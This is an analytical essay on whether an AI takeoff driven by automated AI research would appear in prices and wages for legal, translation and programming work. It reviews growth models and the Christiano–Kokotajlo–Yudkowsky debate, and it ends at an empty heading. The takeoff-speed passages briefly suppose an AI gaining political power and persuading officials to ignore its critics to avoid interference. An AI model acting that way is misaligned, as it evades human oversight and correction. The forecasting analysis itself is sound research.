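# Would a Fast AI Takeoff Show Up in Labor Markets Outside the AI Companies?

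## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities advance far faster than before because AI contributes to its own development. Most people who expect a takeoff think it will begin inside the few companies that build the most capable models, where AI systems already write most of the code. Outside those companies, lawyers, accountants, translators, programmers and analysts sell work that consists mainly of thinking and writing. The question is whether the price of this work would change before, during or only after a takeoff, or whether an observer could learn nothing about a takeoff from it.

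Suppose an AI company's models do most of its research. They suggest experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results, while the human staff choose between directions and look into whatever seems odd. In nine months, the company's best model improves as much as it had in the previous three years. Meanwhile, a law firm still bills clients at the hourly rates its partners set last January. Its associates use an AI tool to summarise documents, and it will hire two graduates in the autumn, as it does every year. Someone who saw only the firm's invoices would conclude that nothing unusual was happening in AI.

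The picture may be wrong. Clients might have insisted on lower rates two years earlier, when they found that a cheap model could draft a lease, or rates might have gone up because AI left the lawyers with only the difficult cases. People easily misunderstand each other about this, partly because "takeoff" and "price" can each mean several things.

### Takeoff and its onset

"Intelligence explosion" is an older term for a fast takeoff. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. "Takeoff" also covers gradual versions. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours contrasts a fast view, in which better algorithms drive an explosion that lasts 3 to 12 months, with a slow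 view, in which chips and robots drive an acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

The difference matters a lot for prices. In the slow version, AI companies pay for each new round of chips out of what customers spend on AI labour, so AI has to take over a lot of ordinary work from people. Wages would be unlikely to stay the same while that happened.

In a software-only takeoff, AI improves rapidly through better algorithms, data and training methods while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this case because a company can use an improved model for further research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A company that already has chips and the money to run them needs rather little from outside customers, so the law firm's rates could stay the same while AI research speeds up. Chan and colleagues also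 think that AI research may be automated before most other work, since it is mostly digital, has clear measures of success and is the work that AI companies know best. If so, a model could be excellent at machine-learning engineering while still giving mediocre tax advice.

The onset of a takeoff is the point at which AI's own contribution first produces a sustained acceleration of AI progress, for example a doubling of the earlier pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a working version of this idea from the safety policy of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause, rather than a faster build-up of chips or other inputs. Without the second condition, a company could meet the definition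 simply by spending more.

Dating the onset is hard even for people who have the company's own data. In August 2026 Anthropic did not believe that its models had reached its early-warning threshold. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, then spent eleven weeks working from internal data and interviews, and found progress running at about twice the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expects to build, not on what it had seen its current models do. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document saying, with some uncertainty, that its newest released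 model fell short.

So well-informed people could place the onset in July, in the autumn, or still in the future. If translation fees had dropped in September, nobody could say with confidence whether the drop came before or after the onset.

### Cognitive services and what people pay for them

Cognitive services are work that people do mainly by thinking, reading and writing, and sell to clients or employers. Examples include legal advice, auditing, translation and programming. The price of cognitive services is what buyers pay for the human part of this work, whether as fees, hourly rates, contract prices or wages.

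Two other prices are easy to confuse with the price of labor. One is what an AI company charges for the use of its model, which can collapse without lowering lawyers' pay. The other is the price of the finished product. A translation agency that uses software for first drafts may halve its price per page while paying its human editors the same hourly rate, so data on the editors' pay would not show the drop.

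Fees and wages can also change separately. A law firm may hire fewer graduates, in which case AI would reduce the number of jobs while the firm's fees and the pay of its remaining staff stayed the same for a while.

### The route from the laboratory to the statistics

For a takeoff to become visible in published prices by the ordinary route, a change has to pass through several stages. A capability first appears inside a company. The company releases it to customers, and firms adopt it, which means that they use it in their ordinary work. Demand for human work falls, fees or wages change, and somebody publishes the figures. Each step along the way can hold the signal up or stop it:

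1. **Capability to release.** A company can limit a model to internal deployment, that is, to use inside the company that built it, so that customers get it months later or never.
2. **Release to adoption.** Firms can take years to buy, test and trust a tool, and some will never reorganise their work around it.
3. **Adoption to lower demand for people.** Firms can spend the time they save on more work or more careful work, and occupational licensing (laws that let only people with a licence sell a service) can oblige them to keep a human in the job anyway.
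4. **Lower demand to lower prices.** Contracts, yearly rate reviews and employers' reluctance to cut pay can keep prices unchanged long after demand has dropped, which economists call price rigidity.
5. **Lower prices to published statistics.** Statisticians collect figures after the event, average the affected services with unaffected ones and publish the result later still.

If a developer holds a model back for four months, a law firm takes a year to adopt it, clients wait another six months for the next rate review, and a fee survey comes out three months after that, the delays total 25 months. These numbers are only an illustration, though four months is plausible for the release lag (the time between a model's first use inside its developer and its availability to outsiders). According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,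 wrote that the company had held its Mythos model back from February to June. If the fast phase of a takeoff lasts 3 to 12 months, even the effects of a model first used on its first day would not appear in the survey until at least a year after the phase ended.

This arithmetic is less damning than it looks, for two reasons. The first is that the chain can start before the onset. It starts with the first model that does the law firm's work well enough, and that model might arrive years before AI does much to speed up AI research. The answer to the whole question therefore depends heavily on whether AI first gains the skills that AI research needs or the skills that clients buy.

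The other reason is that people can skip links by acting on what they expect. A client who expects cheap AI lawyers next year may refuse to sign a three-year contract today, and a firm that expects the same may stop recruiting before it buys any software. The delays might also shrink. 80,000 Hours points out that AI systems able to work as digital employees could drop into existing jobs and so spread much faster than earlier technologies.

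The signal could also be a rise in wages. The same article predicts a wage boom in the early stages of mass automation, because the tasks that AI cannot yet do would become bottlenecks. An observer watching only for falling pay would misread that boom.

### Leading, coincident, lagging, uninformative

Economists have long sorted statistics by when they move. A leading indicator changes direction before the event it is meant to signal, a coincident indicator changes with it, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The Conference Board, the research organisation that took over the official American indexes in 1995, sets out the classic scheme for business cycles in its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*.

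Developers apply for building permits before they hire bricklayers, so permits are a leading indicator and tend to drop ahead of a recession. Employment is a coincident indicator. The average duration of unemployment is a lagging indicator, since employers often hire the long-term unemployed last and the average can keep rising well into a recovery. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Inched Up in April* (2026) still counts building permits and new claims for unemployment insurance among the ten leading components, and payroll employment among the four coincident ones. Labour-market data can therefore lead, coincide or lag depending on the series, and there is no obvious reason why hiring, fees and wages in the professions should all move at the same time.

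The Handbook lists the change in consumer prices for services as a lagging indicator, so service prices are already known to lag in ordinary recessions. This is suggestive, but a takeoff is a different sort of event. An indicator also qualifies only if its timing is consistent over repeated cycles. The Conference Board could check its series against six recessions since 1959, but nobody has observed even one complete takeoff. Any claim about the timing of prices in a takeoff therefore has to rest on how each link works.

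Leading indicators also raise false alarms. According to The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August*, its leading index turns about seven months before the economy does. An old rule of thumb treats three monthly declines in a row as a signal of recession, but the Handbook counts false warnings under that rule in 1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995. An indicator must also arrive promptly to be useful. No quarterly series meets the Handbook's strict standards, because quarterly figures come out too slowly, and an annual survey of legal fees would fall much further short.

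An uninformative indicator is one that an observer would expect to look the same whether or not the event was coming. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a takeoff will begin within a year. Suppose also that legal fees would stay flat this year with probability 0.90 if it were coming and 0.95 if it were not. On seeing flat fees, the observer should revise the 30% to

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.29.

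A change of one percentage point hardly justifies collecting the data. If both probabilities had been 0.90, the estimate would not have changed. Flat fees are strong evidence against a coming takeoff only for someone with good reason to think that a coming takeoff would already have lowered them.

### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that "labour markets won't warn us" can mean at least three things, and evidence that would settle one may be irrelevant to the others.

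One meaning is that prices stay flat until late, which would make them a lagging indicator. This claim depends on slow adoption, licensing and price rigidity, and a well-documented early fall in fees traceable to AI would be direct evidence against it.

Another possibility is that prices fall early for reasons other than a takeoff. A language model might be good enough to take over routine translation but very bad at designing experiments, or a recession might push down consultants' rates. The early fall in fees would match what the claim predicts, but it would be a mistake to read it as the start of a takeoff. The two may still be related, because the same general improvements in models can both lower fees and contribute to a takeoff, so it is unclear how much the fall should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of one.

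The third meaning is that prices never matter because events are decided first. Chan and colleagues warn that the chance to act may be gone once an intelligence explosion has begun, and they want governments to prepare beforehand. If so, even a price that moved on the day the explosion began would come too late to be useful. Data on fees don't bear on this claim, which depends on how long a takeoff lasts and how quickly governments and companies can respond.

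The claims that prices stay flat and that they fall early contradict each other only if they are about the same service over the same period. Prices could easily stay flat for court advocacy while falling early for the translation of product manuals. Someone who argues from translators' fees to the labour market as a whole has probably treated different services as the same.

### Why anyone would look at prices

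The direct measurements are mostly unavailable to outsiders. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies use the relevant systems internally first and that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders being able to tell. They add that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover such use or do not specify what companies must report. Even invited reviewers can publish only part of what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown rivals how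 to go faster, and he accepted that redacting them makes METR's work harder to check.

Public test scores are a limited guide to the pace of AI progress. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), observes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace has not changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos. That argument fails once unreleased models are included. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* mentions three internal models better than any the public had seen. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, tried to judge from outside whether progress was accelerating and found a discrepancy between Anthropic's own capability index and that of the research group Epoch AI. He found no clear explanation, but his best guess was that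 Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks that a model carries out on its own, while Epoch's gives more weight to advanced mathematics.

Thousands of buyers and sellers set prices, hardly any of them care how an AI company's progress looks to investors or regulators, and no AI company can redact the results. Wages are easier to observe than fees, because government statistics offices publish average pay for jobs such as paralegal, while only a law firm and its client know what the client paid after discounts.

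## The scenario arguments: does the economy change before or after a takeoff?

The people who first debated the order of events asked whether AI would visibly change the economy before it became powerful enough to decide anything important. They wrote mostly about world output and hardly at all about professional fees. Their arguments apply only partly to prices, because one profession's fees could halve while world output kept growing at its usual 3–4% a year.

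### Christiano's four-year doubling

The debate uses a definition of slow takeoff from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years have to end before the single year begins. Otherwise almost every takeoff would count as slow, since a growing economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending with that year.

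"Slow" is a misleading word for Christiano's scenario, which includes a four-year doubling of world output. That requires average growth of 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. At 3.5% a year, doubling takes about twenty years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose terms AI Impacts compares with Christiano's, used "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff brings big changes sooner. He expected AI that could push growth to perhaps 50% a year to arrive before AI that could push it to 100%, probably by years.

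Christiano's main reason is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Before anyone has an incredibly capable AI, somebody will have one that is nearly as capable, and he thinks it would be nearly as useful. There is also a financial incentive to build the weaker system first. If a company can raise a certain sum to train a system that could take over the world, somebody could probably have raised half as much six months earlier for a system that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in those six months.

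Humans are the obvious counterexample, since chimpanzees have brains quite like ours but almost none of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make each model as useful as they can, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly.

How smoothly it has to rise is a matter of arithmetic, which the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* sets out for a simple case. Suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, that human output stays at 1, and that AI output triples every year. Output doubles within a year once AI output starts the year equal to human output, because the total then goes from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. Working backwards gives these figures:

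| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

The total grows by a factor of 1.98 between year 0 and year 4, and a little ordinary human growth takes it past 2, so the takeoff is just barely slow in Christiano's sense. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only 12.5% of human output. Nearly all of that output would have been added in the previous year, so no four-year doubling would have come first.

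On these assumptions, economic changes would be visible years ahead only if AI output grows no faster than about threefold a year. In that slower case, AI is already doing a ninth as much work as people two years before the explosive year begins, which would surely show up in somebody's pay. In the faster case, AI is doing about 1% as much work as people one year before, which an annual survey of fees could easily miss.

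### Kokotajlo's reply

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, bases his objection on what he thinks forecasters should care about: the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It may come well before any visible disaster, for instance when a company deploys a dangerous system that everyone believes to be safe.

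Kokotajlo then notes that AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but that each requires its own set of capabilities and follows them after its own delay. He thinks anyone who expects the two to arrive together has the burden of showing that the capabilities are closely related and the delays are similar. In his view, this alone makes output a noisy guide to when the point of no return will come.

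Next he lists ways the point of no return could come first. Political skill might be easier for AI to acquire than the skills that would speed up a whole economy. An AI that replaces office workers has to be cheaper than they are, whereas a single system that costs a million dollars a day could be well worth it as the power behind a political faction. New products need factories and tests, and they have to compete with established firms, while an AI trying to avoid interference may only have to persuade officials to keep ignoring its critics. In another scenario, rival superpowers hoard their best systems, which could speed up growth but don't because nobody can buy them. In yet another, research tools improve so quickly that something decisive exists before earlier inventions have spread through the economy.

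His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its old trend. Growth picked up only around 1850. Someone watching output would have noticed the shift in power long after it had become hard to reverse.

In the comments under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a forum copy of the essay, a reader objected to the example because growth by 1700 was already high by historical standards. Kokotajlo answered that he had chosen 1700 because it was about when things first seemed to be taking off, and that the point of no return had already passed. He offered a compressed modern version in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in 7, and an observer would begin to suspect a new era only at the end of the second doubling. Christiano also objected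 to the precedent, and Kokotajlo writes in a later review, on another forum copy of the essay, that he takes the objection seriously. According to that review, Christiano also replied more generally that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one exists.

Kokotajlo leaves the order open. He allows that the point of no return could come years after growth speeds up, and he argues that output is a poor guide to its timing either way.

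This applies less to fees and wages than it might seem, because the point of no return is a different event from the onset of a takeoff and could come before it or long after. In one of his own scenarios, everyone is alarmed about AI "thanks to all the incredibly profitable applications of weaker AI systems" while output still grows at its normal rate. Those applications would have to be doing somebody's work, so prices in a few professions might well move even if total output growth did not change. His companion scenario points the other way, because a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of its thinking, which is too expensive for work such as drafting a lease.

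### Yudkowsky and the regulated economy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known defender of a sudden takeoff, says he mainly expects economic growth of about 5% a year until the world ends abruptly (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021, a discussion of *Takeoff speeds*). In this scenario there is no period of explosive growth, because no one would be left alive.

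Part of Yudkowsky's reasoning is that self-improving AI has a threshold like that of a nuclear pile. The chain reaction dies out if the neutron multiplication factor is 0.999 and grows exponentially if it is 1.001, though the two designs are almost identical. He thinks a precursor with 95% of the technology could therefore have less than 10% of the effect.

The other part concerns regulation and bears directly on prices. Yudkowsky argues that a lack of cleverness no longer holds back much of the economy. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait is for permission to sell it. In his view, rules account for most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology and keep people from building houses. He expects that a very good AI would meet the same barriers, and that only one powerful enough to get around governments would change much. Christiano replied that he thought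 AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, among other things. He found it improbable that every jurisdiction would refuse to allow this.

A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a forum discussion of similar doubts about growth, suggests that regulation matters a lot when an economy grows by 2 or 3% but probably not much at 20 or 30%. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how growth would reach 20%.

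Even if Yudkowsky is right about housing and medicine, his claim doesn't cover all cognitive work. He mentions translation as a business that is not heavily regulated, and grants that a company might make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months before everyone dies. If he had to bet on a sudden jump in income from AI, he would pick a relatively unregulated field such as coding assistants. So even his view, which leaves the least room for a growth signal, allows translators' and programmers' fees to collapse early. He just doesn't think the collapse would matter, because he expects everyone to die either way.

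Christiano complained about this. He wanted predictions that he and Yudkowsky could check before a catastrophe, and proposed a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before then. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would fit Christiano's view much better than his own. They could not find a comparable observation that would favour Yudkowsky. Slow growth fits Yudkowsky's view and fairly fast growth doesn't refute it, so someone who holds it should learn rather little from any economic data, including fees.

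Christiano's position also implies falling fees less strongly than one might expect. In the exchange he says that Google was then about 1% of the American economy, and that in his scenario Google and its peers might come to 10–20%. He adds that wide adoption "doesn't have to mean that many people". Such a boom could consist mostly of AI companies buying chips, power and buildings to expand their own research. World output might double in four years while a provincial accountant's fees stayed about the same.

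Critics say the GDP definition of a slow takeoff leaves out many possible worlds. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a later forum post, says some people refused to count ChatGPT as evidence for a slow takeoff because they believed governments would block any AI short of a revolutionary one from transforming housing or medicine. The post argues that the debate still needs a term for a period in which very strong AI tools exist without making everybody rich. People could use such tools for AI safety research, for example, even if planning laws kept the tools off building sites. One reply asks which measure would have shown computers replacing typists. Total output would not have, but typists' job advertisements and pay presumably would, which is a reason to look at wages by occupation.

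### A story with dates

Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its order of events is specific enough to compare with the labor market. In late 2026, OpenBrain sells a cheap model that can do what a computer science degree teaches. The market for junior software engineers falls into turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn very well. By then, AI is making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress roughly 50% faster, short of the doubling that would mark an onset.

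In January 2027, an internal model triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and OpenBrain decides not to release it. A stronger model follows in March. The public gets a smaller, cheaper version about four months later, in July. Firms almost entirely stop hiring new programmers, though consultants who help businesses adopt AI do better than ever. By September, another internal model has raised the pace of algorithmic progress to about fifty times the human rate, and outsiders have no comparable model.

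In this scenario, the market for junior programmers changes a few months before the takeoff begins. The gap between the AI OpenBrain has and the AI it sells widens afterwards, so the labor market becomes a worse guide to the takeoff as it proceeds. The early signal also comes from the occupation closest to AI research. Lawyers or auditors looking at demand for their own work would have seen much less evidence of the takeoff.

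A scenario is evidence only that its writers found a sequence of events coherent. This scenario also depends on a strong assumption about how skills spread from one field to another. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that the scenario's writers expect full automation of coding to lead within a year to systems far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

### The case that the economy has to come first

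Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that most of the value of AI will come from automating work across the economy, and comparatively little from automating research. Research is a small part of what people are paid to do, so an AI company seeking the largest return would sell labor of every kind rather than reserve its models for its own research.

That claim is about value and doesn't by itself imply anything about timing. The argument about timing adds that research is hard to automate completely. A researcher has to plan over months, notice faulty instruments and data, work with colleagues and judge which results matter. A system that could do all of that could probably do most office jobs as well. If so, AI would gain the skills that start a takeoff at the same time as the skills that clients buy, or later, and the market for ordinary cognitive work should change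 before AI progress accelerates sharply.

Tom Reed reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He accepts that AI companies may soon automate AI research but denies that this would quickly produce a superintelligence with general abilities. He argues that models become good at what they practise, and that for most work the material for practice does not exist. Programmers left behind the code itself, so a model that learns to predict their code is learning to do their job. For negotiation, management or closing an investment round, the internet contains mostly advice and commentary. Training on that is like teaching a chess program from commentary without any games.

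Better algorithms would not help without data to learn from, and Reed thinks simulation would not either. AI researchers who stayed inside a datacenter could not tell whether a new model had improved at a job none of them had done. Reed points out that even in coding, where checking is easiest, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test of software repair. For some tasks the information does not exist until customers respond to a real offer, which is Friedrich Hayek's old argument about markets. If this is right, AI companies must deploy their models in the economy, slowly and at some expense, before those models can become good at most things.

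One objection to Reed's argument is that humans learn unfamiliar jobs as they go, and automated researchers might invent an algorithm that does the same. Reed doubts that they could pick the right algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. He calls parts of his case guesswork and invites readers to discount it for wishful thinking. His argument seems weakest when it moves from "most data is missing" to "nothing inside the company can replace it", since a company could also hire experts or run small trial businesses. He concedes something like this in a note, saying that the companies might recreate parts of the economy themselves, though it would take a lot of time and money.

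### What would have to be false for prices to stay flat

If Erdil and Barnett are right but fees still stay flat through the onset of a takeoff, the premise most likely to be false is that research skill brings the other office skills with it. Reed gives the best reasons to doubt that premise. If models get good at what they practise, and AI companies have them practise mainly coding and AI research, then research could speed up dramatically while legal work hardly changes. Reed's argument should reassure anyone afraid of a sudden general superintelligence, but it doesn't show that prices will move before a takeoff, because a takeoff can begin without general ability.

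Reed assumes that general ability requires wide deployment. If that is false, a datacenter alone would be enough to produce systems that outdo humans at everything, and fees could stay flat until a release made them fall all at once. If it is true, models must first spend years in law firms and hospitals. But a model can learn from a firm's work as an assistant without anyone's fees dropping, as long as the firm is willing to share its data. Deployment makes a change in prices possible, but something else has to reduce demand for people.

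Christiano's argument that a takeoff would have useful precursors could likewise be right about output but wrong about fees. This would happen if the precursors were useful mainly for AI research, or if any one link between the laboratory and the fee survey failed for the profession in question.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), treats the speed of diffusion and the speed of takeoff as separate points of disagreement. It defines AGI roughly as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. If the two speeds are separate, a law firm's invoices could look normal in the middle of a takeoff because firms adopt AI slowly. Its fees could also fall with no takeoff under way, if capability improves gradually but firms adopt AI quickly.

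Surveyed AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between machines being able to do all work and machines actually doing it. Sarma and colleagues report that the median respondent in a 2023 survey expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labor, which also requires firms to deploy the machines, only by 2116. In 2022, the medians were 2060 and 2164. The 69-year gap is hard to take literally, and question wording can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. Still, many researchers evidently do not assume that jobs will disappear as soon as machines can do them.

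The review's recommendations follow the same split. Governments can adjust workforce policy in response to observed displacement, but should base safety measures on capabilities. The reviewers consider how much AI speeds up AI research to be the most relevant leading indicator of a rapid gain. They want the companies to track it internally, because outsiders' inferences from indirect signals would be "far less reliable".

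## Growth models of AI research that speeds itself up

Whether a takeoff shows up in prices depends partly on how long it lasts. Estimates of its length come from growth models, which economists devised for whole economies and recently applied to AI research. The simplest describe a software-only takeoff, in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

### The growth equation

The standard model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, has two quantities. A is the level of software, meaning how much research work an AI company can get out of a given stock of chips. E is research effort, the number of researchers of a fixed quality, whether human or automated. Software improves at the rate

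dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of constant size would improve software by the same percentage every year. If β were 1, the same team would add the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain would shrink.

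The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. Over the long run, each doubling of research effort produces r doublings of software.

When AI does all the research, effort also depends on software. An improvement that lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers doubles E, so E is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β) for some constant c. The growth rate of software, g, is dA/dt divided by A, or c·A^(λ−β). Since A grows at rate g, A^(λ−β) grows at rate (λ−β)·g, and so does g itself. Therefore

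dg/dt = (λ−β)·g²

When machines do all the research, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 (meaning λ is larger than β), continues at a steady pace if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion, but in this model they would do so only if r is above 1.

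### From full automation to a tenfold pace

The equation has a simple solution, because 1/g falls in a straight line: 1/g = 1/g0 − (λ−β)·t, where g0 is the growth rate on the day AI takes over all the research. The pace is ten times as fast when 1/g has dropped to a tenth of its starting value, which happens after

t = 0.9 / ((λ−β)·g0)

Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so that r = 1.5, and g0 = 1.1 a year, so that software initially improves about threefold a year. Progress then reaches ten times its initial pace after t = 0.9/(0.2 × 1.1), or about 4.1 years. The pace takes 2.3 years to double, so an observer who dated the onset by the doubling would have only another 1.8 years before it reached tenfold.

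Chan and colleagues use the same equation and estimate that after about 17 months, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year brings now. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI. They also assume that the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, which corresponds to a g0 of about 1.6.

Chan and colleagues' takeoff is faster even though its r is lower, at 1.39 against 1.5 in the slower example. r determines only whether progress accelerates. The speed depends on g0 and on the difference λ−β, which is 0.39 in their case and 0.2 in the slower example. Halving both exponents would leave r unchanged and double the takeoff time.

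The starting rate matters just as much, and nobody knows it precisely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how much less computing power a model needs each year to reach the same capability. These range from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 10. The lower figures cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and the factor of 10 covers the whole process of development. The formula turns them into these times:

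| Software improvement per year | g0 | Years to a tenfold pace if λ−β = 0.2 | Years to a tenfold pace if λ−β = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.41 | 11.1 | 5.7 |
| 2.5× | 0.92 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 3× | 1.10 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 3.5× | 1.25 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 10× | 2.30 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

So one model, with inputs that are all fairly respectable, gives anything from one year to eleven.

Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 looks doubtful. It means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but λ is usually taken to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With λ set to 1 and their r unchanged, the 17 months become about two years.

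A tenfold pace also requires enough room for improvement. Software has to become about 370 times better in Chan and colleagues' case, and 100,000 times better in the slower example. They accept that physical limits will eventually push r below 1, but don't claim to know at what point. If the limits are fairly close, the slow takeoff might never reach a tenfold pace.

### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but their 90% intervals are wide. The interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one entirely above 1, and the other two are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess.

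The data are crude. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas helped. They also measured the fall in the cost of training a model, although the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the cost of running one.

A more serious problem is that the number of chips grew during the same years that the software improved. Chan and colleagues point out that some inventions, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help a lot in large training runs but little in small ones. If some of the progress credited to researchers needed the extra chips, r would be lower in a takeoff with a fixed stock of chips. The effect could be large. Tadepalli cites a study that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and attributes 2,700-fold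 of it to changes that depend on scale, leaving about 2.6-fold from changes that don't.

Cunningham and colleagues explain that this may be too pessimistic. Researchers who knew they would soon have more chips had little reason to look for ideas that work without them, and they might find such ideas if the chips stopped coming. Most estimates of r also contain errors in the other direction, because they ignore improvements that developers make after pretraining and treat many mediocre researchers as a substitute for one excellent researcher.

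### What could slow the loop down

The basic equation leaves out experiments, but AI researchers spend much of their time on them, and experiments use chips. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software-only takeoff is impossible. Better algorithms would not remove the obstacle by themselves, since they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments to large models, and automated researchers might get better at it. Chan and colleagues think the question needs more data. An attempt to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips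 was inconclusive.

AI might also be unable to do some research tasks. Tadepalli models this by assuming that research consists of many interdependent tasks and that people do the ones AI cannot. Suppose AI can do 80% of the tasks and the company can run unlimited copies of it. If the company needs the tasks in fixed proportions, research capacity can rise at most fivefold, because the same staff now spend all their time on the remaining fifth. If more work on some tasks can partly make up for less on others, the limit is about 62-fold at Tadepalli's baseline degree of substitution. The remaining 20% could therefore be a severe bottleneck or a mild one, and no one has good data on which tasks will remain.

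Long training runs are a different kind of problem because they take time no matter how many researchers there are. Runs can currently last three months or more. Ord (2026) focuses on this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls it the generation time, meaning the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build.

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so g becomes infinite at a definite date, about 4.5 years after full automation in the slower example. Nobody expects that to happen. Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. With a minimum generation time, capability could still grow faster than exponentially, but only if each round brought a bigger improvement than the last.

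In Chan and colleagues' case, software initially improves about 1.5-fold in three months. At ten times that pace, it would have to improve nearly 60-fold in three months. If all the improvement had to come from a new three-month training run, each run would have to produce a jump that large. The constraint is weaker in practice because developers can also improve a model after training, which takes less time.

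Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would instead improve software by roughly the same proportion. Progress would then speed up as rounds got shorter and hold at a faster, steady pace once they could get no shorter. If rounds went from three months to one and each still improved software 1.5-fold, the pace would triple and stay there until AI approached a ceiling. That would count as a takeoff on the definition used here, since the pace would have more than doubled, but the speedup would never reach tenfold.

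### Is the loop strong enough yet?

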